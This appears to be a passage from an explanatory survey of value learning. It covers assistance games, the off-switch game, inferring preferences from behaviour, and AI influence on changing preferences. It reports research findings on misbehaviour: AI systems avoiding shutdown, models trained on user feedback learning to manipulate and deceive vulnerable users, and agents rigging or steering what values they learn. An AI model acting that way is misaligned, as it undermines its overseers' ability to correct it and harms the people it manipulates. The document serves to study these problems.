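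Suppose an AI convinces someone who was wrong in a quarrel that they were right, and they never find out. They feel better, report a satisfying life and regret nothing. A hedonist would say the false belief hasn't harmed the person, while anyone who thinks that knowing the truth is part of a good life would say it has. Asking the person again in a year would not settle which view is right.

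## Learning an unknown value function

Measuring well-being and pooling preferences both require a designer to decide in advance what the machine should maximise. A designer who can't decide could instead give the machine several candidate utility functions and have it learn which one is right. Until then, it would weigh the candidates against each other and would often do better by asking people before acting.

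### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, starts from a worry about reinforcement learning. Maximising expected reward doesn't match human goals, so a very capable agent of this kind would often work at cross-purposes to people. Dewey proposes a *value learner*, which chooses the action with the highest value of

sum over histories *h* of P(*h* given the action) × [sum over candidates *U* of P(*U* given *h*) × *U*(*h*)]

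A history is the complete record of what the agent has done and observed. The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for a history, weighting each candidate by how likely it is to be right given that history. The outer sum averages that result over the histories that might follow the action.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates Dewey's formula with a drone that delivers a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two places are equally likely, delivering to the right one is worth 1, and finding out where the person is reduces the total by 0.1. The formula scores each future with the probabilities that the drone will have by then. Checking first is therefore worth 0.9 and delivering without checking is worth 0.5, so the drone checks. If it judged the future by its present mixture of the two goals, each destination would be worth 0.5 whatever it found out, and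 checking would only lower the total by 0.1.

The inner sum depends only on the history, so it is a utility function over histories. A value learner is therefore an ordinary maximiser with one complicated utility function, which the designer has written as a list of candidates and a rule for weighing evidence. Dewey's agents can learn any initially unknown utility function, but only if the designer specifies what counts as evidence about it. An agent may also be able to influence the evidence it receives. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines this problem.

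### Choosing between two welfare rules

Suppose a designer is unsure whether a machine should maximise the average welfare of Ana, Ben and Cleo or the welfare of whichever of them is worst off. The machine starts with equal credence, or degree of belief, in each goal.

| Option | Average welfare | Worst-off person's welfare | Expected score at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.33 | 1 | 2.67 |
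| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5.33 | 3 | 4.17 |

The machine chooses B. If its credence in the average is *p*, C has an expected score of 5.33*p* + 3(1 − *p*), while B scores 5 whichever rule is right. C has the higher expected score only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 86%. The threshold is high because switching from B to C gains a third of a point if the average is right but loses 2 points if the worst-off rule is right.

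If the machine could learn which rule is right before choosing, it would pick C under one rule and B under the other. At equal credence, its expected score would be (5.33 + 5)/2, or about 5.17, so learning first gains about 0.17 points. The gain is largest, at 0.29, when *p* is 6/7 and B and C have equal expected scores without learning.

People can benefit from working out their values too. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that, under quite general conditions, someone who refines their values before acting can expect to do better. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and think one person's gain must be the other's loss. After reflection, they realise the arborist mostly wants the seeds and the baker mostly wants the rind.

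But it isn't clear what the machine in the three-person example should observe. It could watch Ana, Ben and Cleo for years without learning whether the average or the worst-off person matters more, unless its designer had decided that certain observations count as evidence for one rule. The designer might use people's answers to moral questions, but would then have to decide whose answers to count and how reliable they are.

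### A common scale for the candidates

The threshold of 6/7 also depends on the units. A designer could replace average welfare with total welfare, which ranks A, B and C in the same order but triples every number. C then beats B whenever *p* is above 2/3. At a credence of 75%, the machine picks B if the designer used the average and C if the designer used the total.

*Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (Riedener, 2015) defends maximising expected value across theories of what is good. Its argument resembles Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities and relies on the same kinds of premises. It still requires a way to compare a unit of value in one theory with a unit in another, which is the same kind of problem as comparing utilities between people.

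Riedener gives the example of a pill that can relieve either a person's mild pain or an animal's much greater pain. Someone unsure how much animals matter has to compare what is at stake if they matter a great deal with what is at stake if they don't. Riedener argues that such comparisons are generally possible, but that some plausible theories may not be precisely comparable.

A designer could avoid the comparison by rescaling the candidate value functions to the same range, as relative utilitarianism does with people's utilities. The threshold for choosing C then falls to 60%. But removing A changes the scales and lowers the threshold to 50%, even though the machine would never have chosen A.

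### Assistance games

Dewey's formula does not specify where the evidence comes from. In an assistance game, it comes from a person who knows the goal and can help the machine learn it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game between a human H and a robot R. The game begins with a random draw of a state of the world and a parameter θ (theta), which describes what H values. Both players know the probability of each possible θ, but only H observes its actual value. At each step, both players see the state and act, and both receive the same reward, R(state, H's action, R's action; θ). The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

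Under the shared reward, the robot helps the person get what they want without adopting those wants itself. If someone's behaviour every morning shows that they want coffee, the robot should bring them coffee, not want it for itself. The shared reward also gives both players a reason to communicate, since the human gets more help, and the robot more reward, when the human teaches the robot what they want.

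R uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ from the human's actions, multiplying the probability of each θ by the chance that a human with that θ would have acted that way. In one example, H and R make paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each, where θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. H makes two items, and then R makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose H makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If R sees two staples, θ must be below 1/3 and averages 1/6. R then expects 90 staples to be worth 75 and the mixed batch 50, so it makes staples.

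Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour on the assumption that they are doing the task as well as they can. In an assistance game, doing only that can be a poor strategy for the person. If θ is 0.49, H's own two items are worth most if both are staples (1.02, against 1.00 for one of each). But R would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and would respond to one of each by making the mixed batch, worth 50. H should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In the best pair of policies, H makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach the robot, not just show it how an expert would do the task.

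An assistance game also differs from RLHF, which rewards whatever annotators approve of. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ, so the assistant gains nothing by making the human think it has done well.

### The off switch

A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee can't fetch it if someone switches the robot off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows that the robot's uncertainty about its goal can remove this reason.

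The robot has three choices. It can take an action, which gives the human utility *U*. It can switch itself off, which gives 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know *U*.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. There is a 60% chance that Alice would benefit, by 30 on average. If Rob asks, she says yes when she would benefit, and otherwise says no and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

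In general, deferring beats the best alternative by the smaller of two amounts:

- the expected harm that the human prevents (here 0.4 × 20 = 8)
- the expected benefit that the human allows (here 0.6 × 30 = 18)

Deferring is strictly better than both acting and switching off whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot is confident that *U* is positive. For example, if it believes Alice's utility is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90, booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, while asking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

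The proof assumes that the human allows the action exactly when it does no harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. They also study people who make occasional mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

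σ² × (average rate at which the chance of permission rises with *U*) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is the value gained because interruptions depend on *U*, and the second is the value that would be lost if they happened at random. More uncertainty makes the first term more important, but a designer can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that underestimates what it knows is less useful. The model also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

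### When deferring stops paying

Neth points out that Alice might lie, deceive herself or be misheard. Suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε. For the hotel that Rob expects her to like, asking is now worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40, the value of booking without asking, once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation applies to the hotel Rob is less sure of and to one Rob is certain Alice would like.

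| Alice's possible utility | Book without asking | Ask a perfectly reliable Alice | Misleading answers at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 50 | any at all |

A robot with significant doubts keeps deferring even to someone who is wrong almost a third of the time, while a confident robot stops deferring if the person is wrong even occasionally. People most need to be able to stop the confident robot if its confidence is misplaced.

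Neth accepts that it can be rational for Rob to overrule an unreliable Alice, but only if Rob started with sensible probabilities. The off-switch argument was meant to show that designers who can't specify the right reward function could rely on the robot to defer. If deference depends on the robot's starting probabilities, designers have to specify those correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

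Rob can also listen to Alice without deferring to her. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, as long as it can ignore the answer and book anyway. A theorem that free information never hurts therefore guarantees that Rob will listen, but not that it will defer.

Even that guarantee can fail for agents that give extra weight to worst cases or lack precise probabilities, because they sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated agent should expect to make some mistakes. Neth concludes that anyone who wants to prove that an AI system will defer must either make strong assumptions that may not hold for real systems or make weaker ones that hold more widely but prove little.

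Unequal information can also prevent deference. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) find that when the human and the AI see different things, an AI that plays optimally will sometimes avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their expected payoff, but it can make the AI defer less.

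### Separating values from mistakes

In all of these games, the robot has a model of how the human's values lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such a model, an observer can learn almost nothing about a person's values from their behaviour. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function, which contains what the person values, and a planner, which contains all the person's skills and biases and turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour that the pair produces.

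Any reward function fits any behaviour if it comes with a suitable planner. Cleo, for example, always chooses B over C and C over A. Perhaps B is best for Cleo and Cleo chooses well, perhaps B is worst and Cleo always picks the worst option available, or perhaps Cleo values nothing and acts this way out of habit. These explanations make the same predictions in every situation, so more observations can't distinguish between them. For any policy a machine adopts, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and under which the policy's loss is at least half the greatest possible.

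Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't single out the correct one. "Cleo does these things regardless of what Cleo values" and "Cleo values doing exactly these things" both take little more than a description of the behaviour. The correct explanation has to separate the behaviour into values and biases, and the biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if a machine found the correct explanation, reversing both the values and the planner would give an explanation about as simple,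 with exactly the opposite values.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann's results apply only to languages they consider reasonable. They argue informally, but don't prove, that the correct explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones.

### Assumptions that make values identifiable

Learning values from behaviour therefore requires assumptions about how people make mistakes. The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose better options and their errors are random. The Bradley–Terry model is an example. With enough data, it determines the difference in utility between any two options, measured relative to the noise.

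However, the model treats every consistent mistake as a preference. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit smokes on nine evenings out of ten. The model assigns smoking a value for the smoker that is log 9, or about 2.2 units, higher than not smoking, because σ(2.2) is about 0.9. Another year of similar observations would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

A designer can instead build particular biases into the model of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Such a model could infer that the smoker wants to quit but gives too much weight to the next ten minutes. But the designer has to decide that impatience is a bias rather than part of what the smoker values, and think of every other bias that matters.

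People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so a machine could also learn from these judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. But these assumptions vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Whoever selects the judges or writes the questions therefore influences which values the machine learns.

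Asking people directly what they value doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is another piece of behaviour. Inferring values from answers requires assuming that people know their own values and report them honestly. It also requires assuming that a single value function exists. London and Mohseni note that it may not exist if some values can't be traded off against each other.

### Means mistaken for ends

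A learner can infer the wrong values even if the person makes no mistakes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case a good assistant would cook more vegetables, and in the second it would look for a healthier ice cream.

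They construct an example with three states to show how much damage this confusion can do. The first state is neutral and leads, after a long wait, to an unpleasant second state. The second can lead to a third, which brings a large reward and leads back to the first. Holidays can have this structure. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing −1, and a day's holiday 100. Each ordinary day brings a 1% chance to start packing, and ordinary life resumes after the holiday. Someone who packs and then leaves at every opportunity gains 99 points every 102 days on average, or about 0.97 a day.

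Now suppose an assistant has learned that packing is worth 2 points instead of −1, because its owner always seems keen to do it. The assistant calculates that taking holidays is worth (2 + 100)/102, or 1 point a day, while packing forever is worth 2 points a day. It therefore has its owner pack every day and never leave. The true result is −1 point a day, the lowest average any policy could achieve, though the learned reward was wrong by only 3 points for one kind of day.

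Marklund and colleagues define the confusion precisely. The *reward* of a state is what it is worth in itself, while its *value* also includes the rewards that the person can expect to follow from it. A proxy conflates the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

In the holiday example, any β above about 2% leads to endless packing. They prove that any degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst possible outcome if the reward at the end is large enough and the wait is long enough.

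Standard reward learning can produce this error. People comparing two short clips of behaviour tend to consider what is likely to happen after each clip ends, but the usual method assumes that they judge only what happens within it. If every clip shows a single step, the method learns the value function and treats it as the reward function. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect similar trouble where the best states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards them is easy to repeat. An assistant that could tell means from ends perfectly would avoid the problem, but they doubt this is feasible.

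### Values missing from the list

A value learner can recover from a bad guess only if the right function is among its candidates. Under Bayes' rule, a function that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

The machine choosing between average welfare and the worst-off rule can never pick A, because A scores below B under both. But if Ben's life is affected four times as much as the table indicates, A has the highest total welfare. Ben might complain bitterly about B and C, but the machine could only treat his complaints as noise or shift its credence between two rules that both rule out A. Armstrong and Mindermann, citing work by Milli and colleagues, warn that a wrong model of human rewards can lead a machine to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

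Deference fails for the same reason. In the bottom row of the hotel table, Rob assigns zero probability to Alice disliking the hotel. If she says no, Rob can only conclude that her answer was misleading. So Rob gains nothing by asking, and loses something if there is any chance of error.

Even a merely lopsided prior can prevent correction if the human has few chances to act. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. At one point, the first shape, which the person wants, needs a block on the side. The second needs one block on the side and one on top, in either order. A robot that expects the person to act as if working alone thinks a side block is certain if the person wants the first shape and 50% likely if they want the second. If its prior for the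 first shape is *b*, a side block raises this to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). Starting from 30%, the robot reaches only 46%, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the result would also have been the wrong shape. If the robot's prior for the wrong shape is above two-thirds, the person cannot prevent this outcome.

A robot that expects to be taught instead concludes from a block on the side that the person wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have made that clear by putting a block on top. The person can now correct the robot whatever its prior, as long as that prior gives the right shape some probability.

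Dewey's formula lets a designer include a vast range of candidates, which makes it less likely that the right one is missing. But a longer list takes more computation, and the LessWrong entry on value learning compares Dewey's agent to AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no real computer could run. A longer list also includes more of the strange explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, so the designer still has to decide how probable each one is.

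### How far assistance games have been solved

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals in a version of the video game Minecraft. A human player sees the plan of a house, and an assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

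A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

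The results depend on how well the simulated human matches real people. Models that only maximised reward finished at least 96% of a house within five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The most useful model combined planning with imitation of recorded players. Human participants rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant fine-tuned to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would break others like them.

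This is good evidence that a machine can act well when it is very uncertain about a goal, but weaker evidence that it can learn values, because the players had a blueprint and the training procedure could check every block against it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. One model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge from the task description whether the assistant had completed it. In programming, the goal could be a set of hidden tests. Somebody would still have to write the tasks and tests, and the assistant would learn to work out which of them a user had in mind.

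Finding the best policies for an assistance game is intractable in general, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which one informative action is enough to reveal the goal. In these games, a short calculation gives an exactly optimal pair of policies. The researchers tested this on the block-building task.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds and have to develop a common language as they go. In each round, the person has a preference and acts on it. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are 10^20 pairs of policies to choose from. The paper's algorithms nevertheless run efficiently and, over time, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%,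 of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an open question closely related to P versus NP. The average shortfall from the 63% halves with every sixteenfold increase in the number of rounds, or with every fourfold increase if the two agree on a code beforehand.

These guarantees assume that the assistant observes the true reward after every round. For a target like welfare, that would require someone to have already solved the problem of measuring it. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round, so the assistant's actions can't affect it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences depend on earlier rounds.

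## Targets for preferences that change or can be influenced

In an assistance game, the person's values stay fixed while the robot learns them. Real preferences change, and an AI assistant can be one of the causes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her some. Her earlier and later preferences conflict, so the goal of satisfying her preferences doesn't settle what the assistant should do.

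The assistant can also affect which preferences Alice ends up with. If training rewards it for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then be truly satisfied with a way of living that would have horrified her at the start.

### A person who changes along the way

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state: their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate events. Each action can change both the world and the person, so the model specifies

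P(next state and next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the action)

The designer now has to decide which θ should score each action. The choice doesn't matter if one policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. Otherwise the target is ambiguous, even if the designer knows exactly how the person could change and what they would think at every stage.

In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step, say each day, whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next day. If it doesn't, he goes back to his usual self. The usual Bob gives a day without conspiracy theories 10 points and a day with them −100. The converted Bob gives them −100 and 100. Over three days, the totals are:

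| Plan | Judged by the usual Bob | Judged by the converted Bob | Each day judged by Bob as he is that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show them | −300 | 300 | 100 |

No mixed plan beats the better of these two plans in any column. In the last column, the first day of conspiracy theories scores −100 because Bob still dislikes them, and the next two days score 100 each because he has come to like them. Over only two days, leaving him alone would have scored 20 and the conspiracy theories 0.

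Adding up the last column to conclude that Bob is better off converted requires comparing units between two versions of Bob, which is the same problem as comparing Ana's welfare with Ben's. If we multiply the usual Bob's numbers by ten, his preferences stay the same, but leaving him alone now has the higher total however long the plan lasts. Carroll and colleagues add that if the usual Bob could inflate his numbers to protect himself, the converted Bob could do the same, and neither would have a reason to stop.

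### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Bob, who starts as his usual self, and to Derek, whose case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI could motivate him to pursue it, but he would then hate a poet's life.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Best plan for Bob | Best plan for Derek |
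|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him, then stop at the last step |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
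| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Judging everything by a person's *initial* preferences can lock those preferences in or change the person as a side effect, even though it seems to remove any reason to change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the best plan under this objective is to keep him that way, and to convert him again if he recovers. Derek originally wanted to be a poet, so a poet's life scores highly and the AI keeps him in it, even though he now rates it at −10 at every step. A developer comes close to this objective by fitting a reward model to a user's current preferences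 and then optimising long conversations against it.

The *final* objective limits an AI's influence on preferences the least, because it ignores the preferences people had beforehand. The AI converts Bob even when it plans for only one day, since the converted Bob gives that day 100 points and the usual Bob would have given a quiet day only 10. With Derek, the AI stops pushing at the last step so that he regains his ambition in time to approve of the poetry he hated writing. Ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

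In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

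Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly follow the *real-time* objective. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who can change once and never change back. They prove that if the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, the real-time objective favours causing the change whenever the plan is long enough.

A *myopic* system, which looks only one step ahead, has no incentive to influence people when the reward comes later, but it can still have one when the reward is immediate. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but leaves the reader disillusioned tomorrow, and only a system that plans further ahead would take that disillusionment into account. A myopic system would also keep Bob converted if he was already converted when it encountered him.

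The *natural shifts* objective scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI. This allows people to change their minds on their own, but not with the AI's help. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) similarly proposes that an agent may respond to a "delicate" part of the world, such as someone's preferences, but may not use it as a means to an end. In one test, a person blocks a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent shoves them into the water, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round. Removing the motive for deliberate influence doesn't prevent side effects. Derek would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so an AI with the natural shifts objective still pushes him into poetry.

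The *constrained* objective allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This rules out all influence on preferences, including a tutor getting a student to enjoy mathematics. In most of the paper's examples, the best permitted policy is to do nothing.

With a *privileged* objective, the designer picks one version of the person as the judge. Gabriel's informed preferences could play this role. This works if the designer picks well, but the objective doesn't specify which version to pick, and picking Derek's ambitious self still makes him miserable.

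*ParetoUD*, the paper's most distinctive proposal, accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Bob's usual self rates any plan with even one day of conspiracy theories below doing nothing, so only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues consider this caution ParetoUD's main weakness. The other seven objectives can all recommend policies that some version of the person rates below having no AI.

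ParetoUD can also permit influence that makes someone's days worse. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always falls one short of his target. An AI can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His rating of an ordinary day then falls from −1 to −5, mostly because of the anxiety, yet ParetoUD recommends this plan. It compares policies separately for each version of Charlie, and the anxious Charlie is equally anxious under every policy, so his anxiety doesn't affect the comparison.

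A cleverer formula would not solve the problem, as another example shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100. These are exactly Bob's numbers, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. Yet many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might approve of nudging Diana. One can reply that the model must be missing whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is part of the explanation, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant.

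### When an agent can steer what it learns

A value learner can have a similar incentive even if nobody's preferences change. While it is still learning which values are right, it acts on provisional ones, which can give it a reason to learn some values rather than others. Armstrong calls the result *motivated value selection*. For example, an agent might question someone who is tired, ask a leading question, or not ask at all.

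Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake or death scores one point if it is the right goal. The agent could ask which goal is right, and it already knows that the answer would be cake. If it asks, it will bake the cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still give killing a 50% chance of being right, so three deaths will have an expected score of 1.5, and it therefore chooses not to ask.

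The incentive disappears if, for every candidate utility function *u*, every action *a* and every fact *h*,

expected probability that *u* is right, given *h* and *a* = current probability that *u* is right, given *h*

Armstrong calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn, but it can't expect its own actions to shift its beliefs about values in a particular direction. An agent that knows it would be told "cake" if it asked must therefore already be certain that cake is right. It then scores three deaths at 0 and bakes a cake whether or not it asks.

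*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function the agent should expect to learn. Suppose a machine is unsure whether to follow the total welfare rule or the worst-off rule, and must ask either Ana or Cleo and treat the answer as final. It knows that Ana will say total welfare and Cleo will say worst-off. If it asks Ana, it will choose C and score 16. If it asks Cleo, it will choose B and score 5. It therefore asks Ana to get the higher score.

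Now suppose that asking Ana costs each of the three people 3 points.

| Plan | Score under the rule it learns | Total welfare | Worst-off person's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Ana, then choose C | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Ask Cleo, then choose B | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The machine still asks Ana, although this plan is worse under both rules. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a sacrifice like this. They also prove that any riggable process can lead to one if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

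Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to making the other side win. Whether or not it does this, there is a 50% chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the change, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong's earlier condition rules this out because it must hold given any fact, including that the coin lands heads.

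A stronger safeguard is to make the process *uninfluenceable*, so that the right reward function depends on a fact the agent can discover but not change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that assistance games work this way. The safeguard fails if the robot can change the person's values, as the AI can change Bob's.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, a designer could tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent could write its own message, but that would be no evidence of what the person would have written. The drawback is that the reward cannot reflect anything people learn with the agent's help. The researchers also concede that a process people can modify while it runs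 will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle much in advance.

Armstrong's other remedy is to compensate the agent for changes of goal. When its utility function changes from *u* to *v*, its score becomes

*v* − (expected *v* after the change) + (expected *u* without the change)

A machine that expects a value of 5 under its old rule and 16 under its new one would expect 16 − 16 + 5 = 5 after the switch, so it has no reason to seek or resist the switch. But it would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now, and it may have no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its goals.

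### Governing how preferences form

If AI systems inevitably shape what people want, forbidding influence is not a realistic option. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that alignment should govern how preferences form instead of satisfying a snapshot of them. They think ParetoUD reduces alignment to triviality because it would so often recommend inaction. Their system tries to improve a person's true well-being over time, which it can only estimate, subject to limits on how it may change the person:

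- *Inner coherence*: it must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person must largely approve of what happened when they look back at the end.
- *Bounded influence*: their preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would be under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors that affect their preferences must not grow.
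- *Empowerment*: the less certain the system is about what they want, the more it must keep their options open.

These limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because they use information that the reward numbers omit. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, which violates epistemic integrity, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, since he would approve of his conversion once converted.

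Bounded influence matters more when an AI changes what someone cares about without misleading them, but Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline or the size of the limits. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Their formula compares the person's average preferences under the AI with the average under the baseline, so an AI that was equally likely to push someone a long way in either direction could appear to have no influence.

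Any such limit requires distinguishing real changes in preference from noise, which is hard even when no AI is influencing people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some cases over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time. Some came to rely on fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random. An AI should perhaps follow a considered change of mind but not a lapse of attention, and people's choices alone don't reliably show which has occurred.

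Asking people whether an AI has distorted their values can miss distortions they don't regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, has this limitation because it requires explicit evidence that users connect their regret or discomfort to the AI's influence. The requirement does avoid blaming the AI for ordinary moral growth.

Too little change can also be harmful. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants pull them towards a record of their past values while the world around them changes. If we leave out social influence and random variation, their equations imply that a person's values trail behind those that suit a steadily changing world by

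(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

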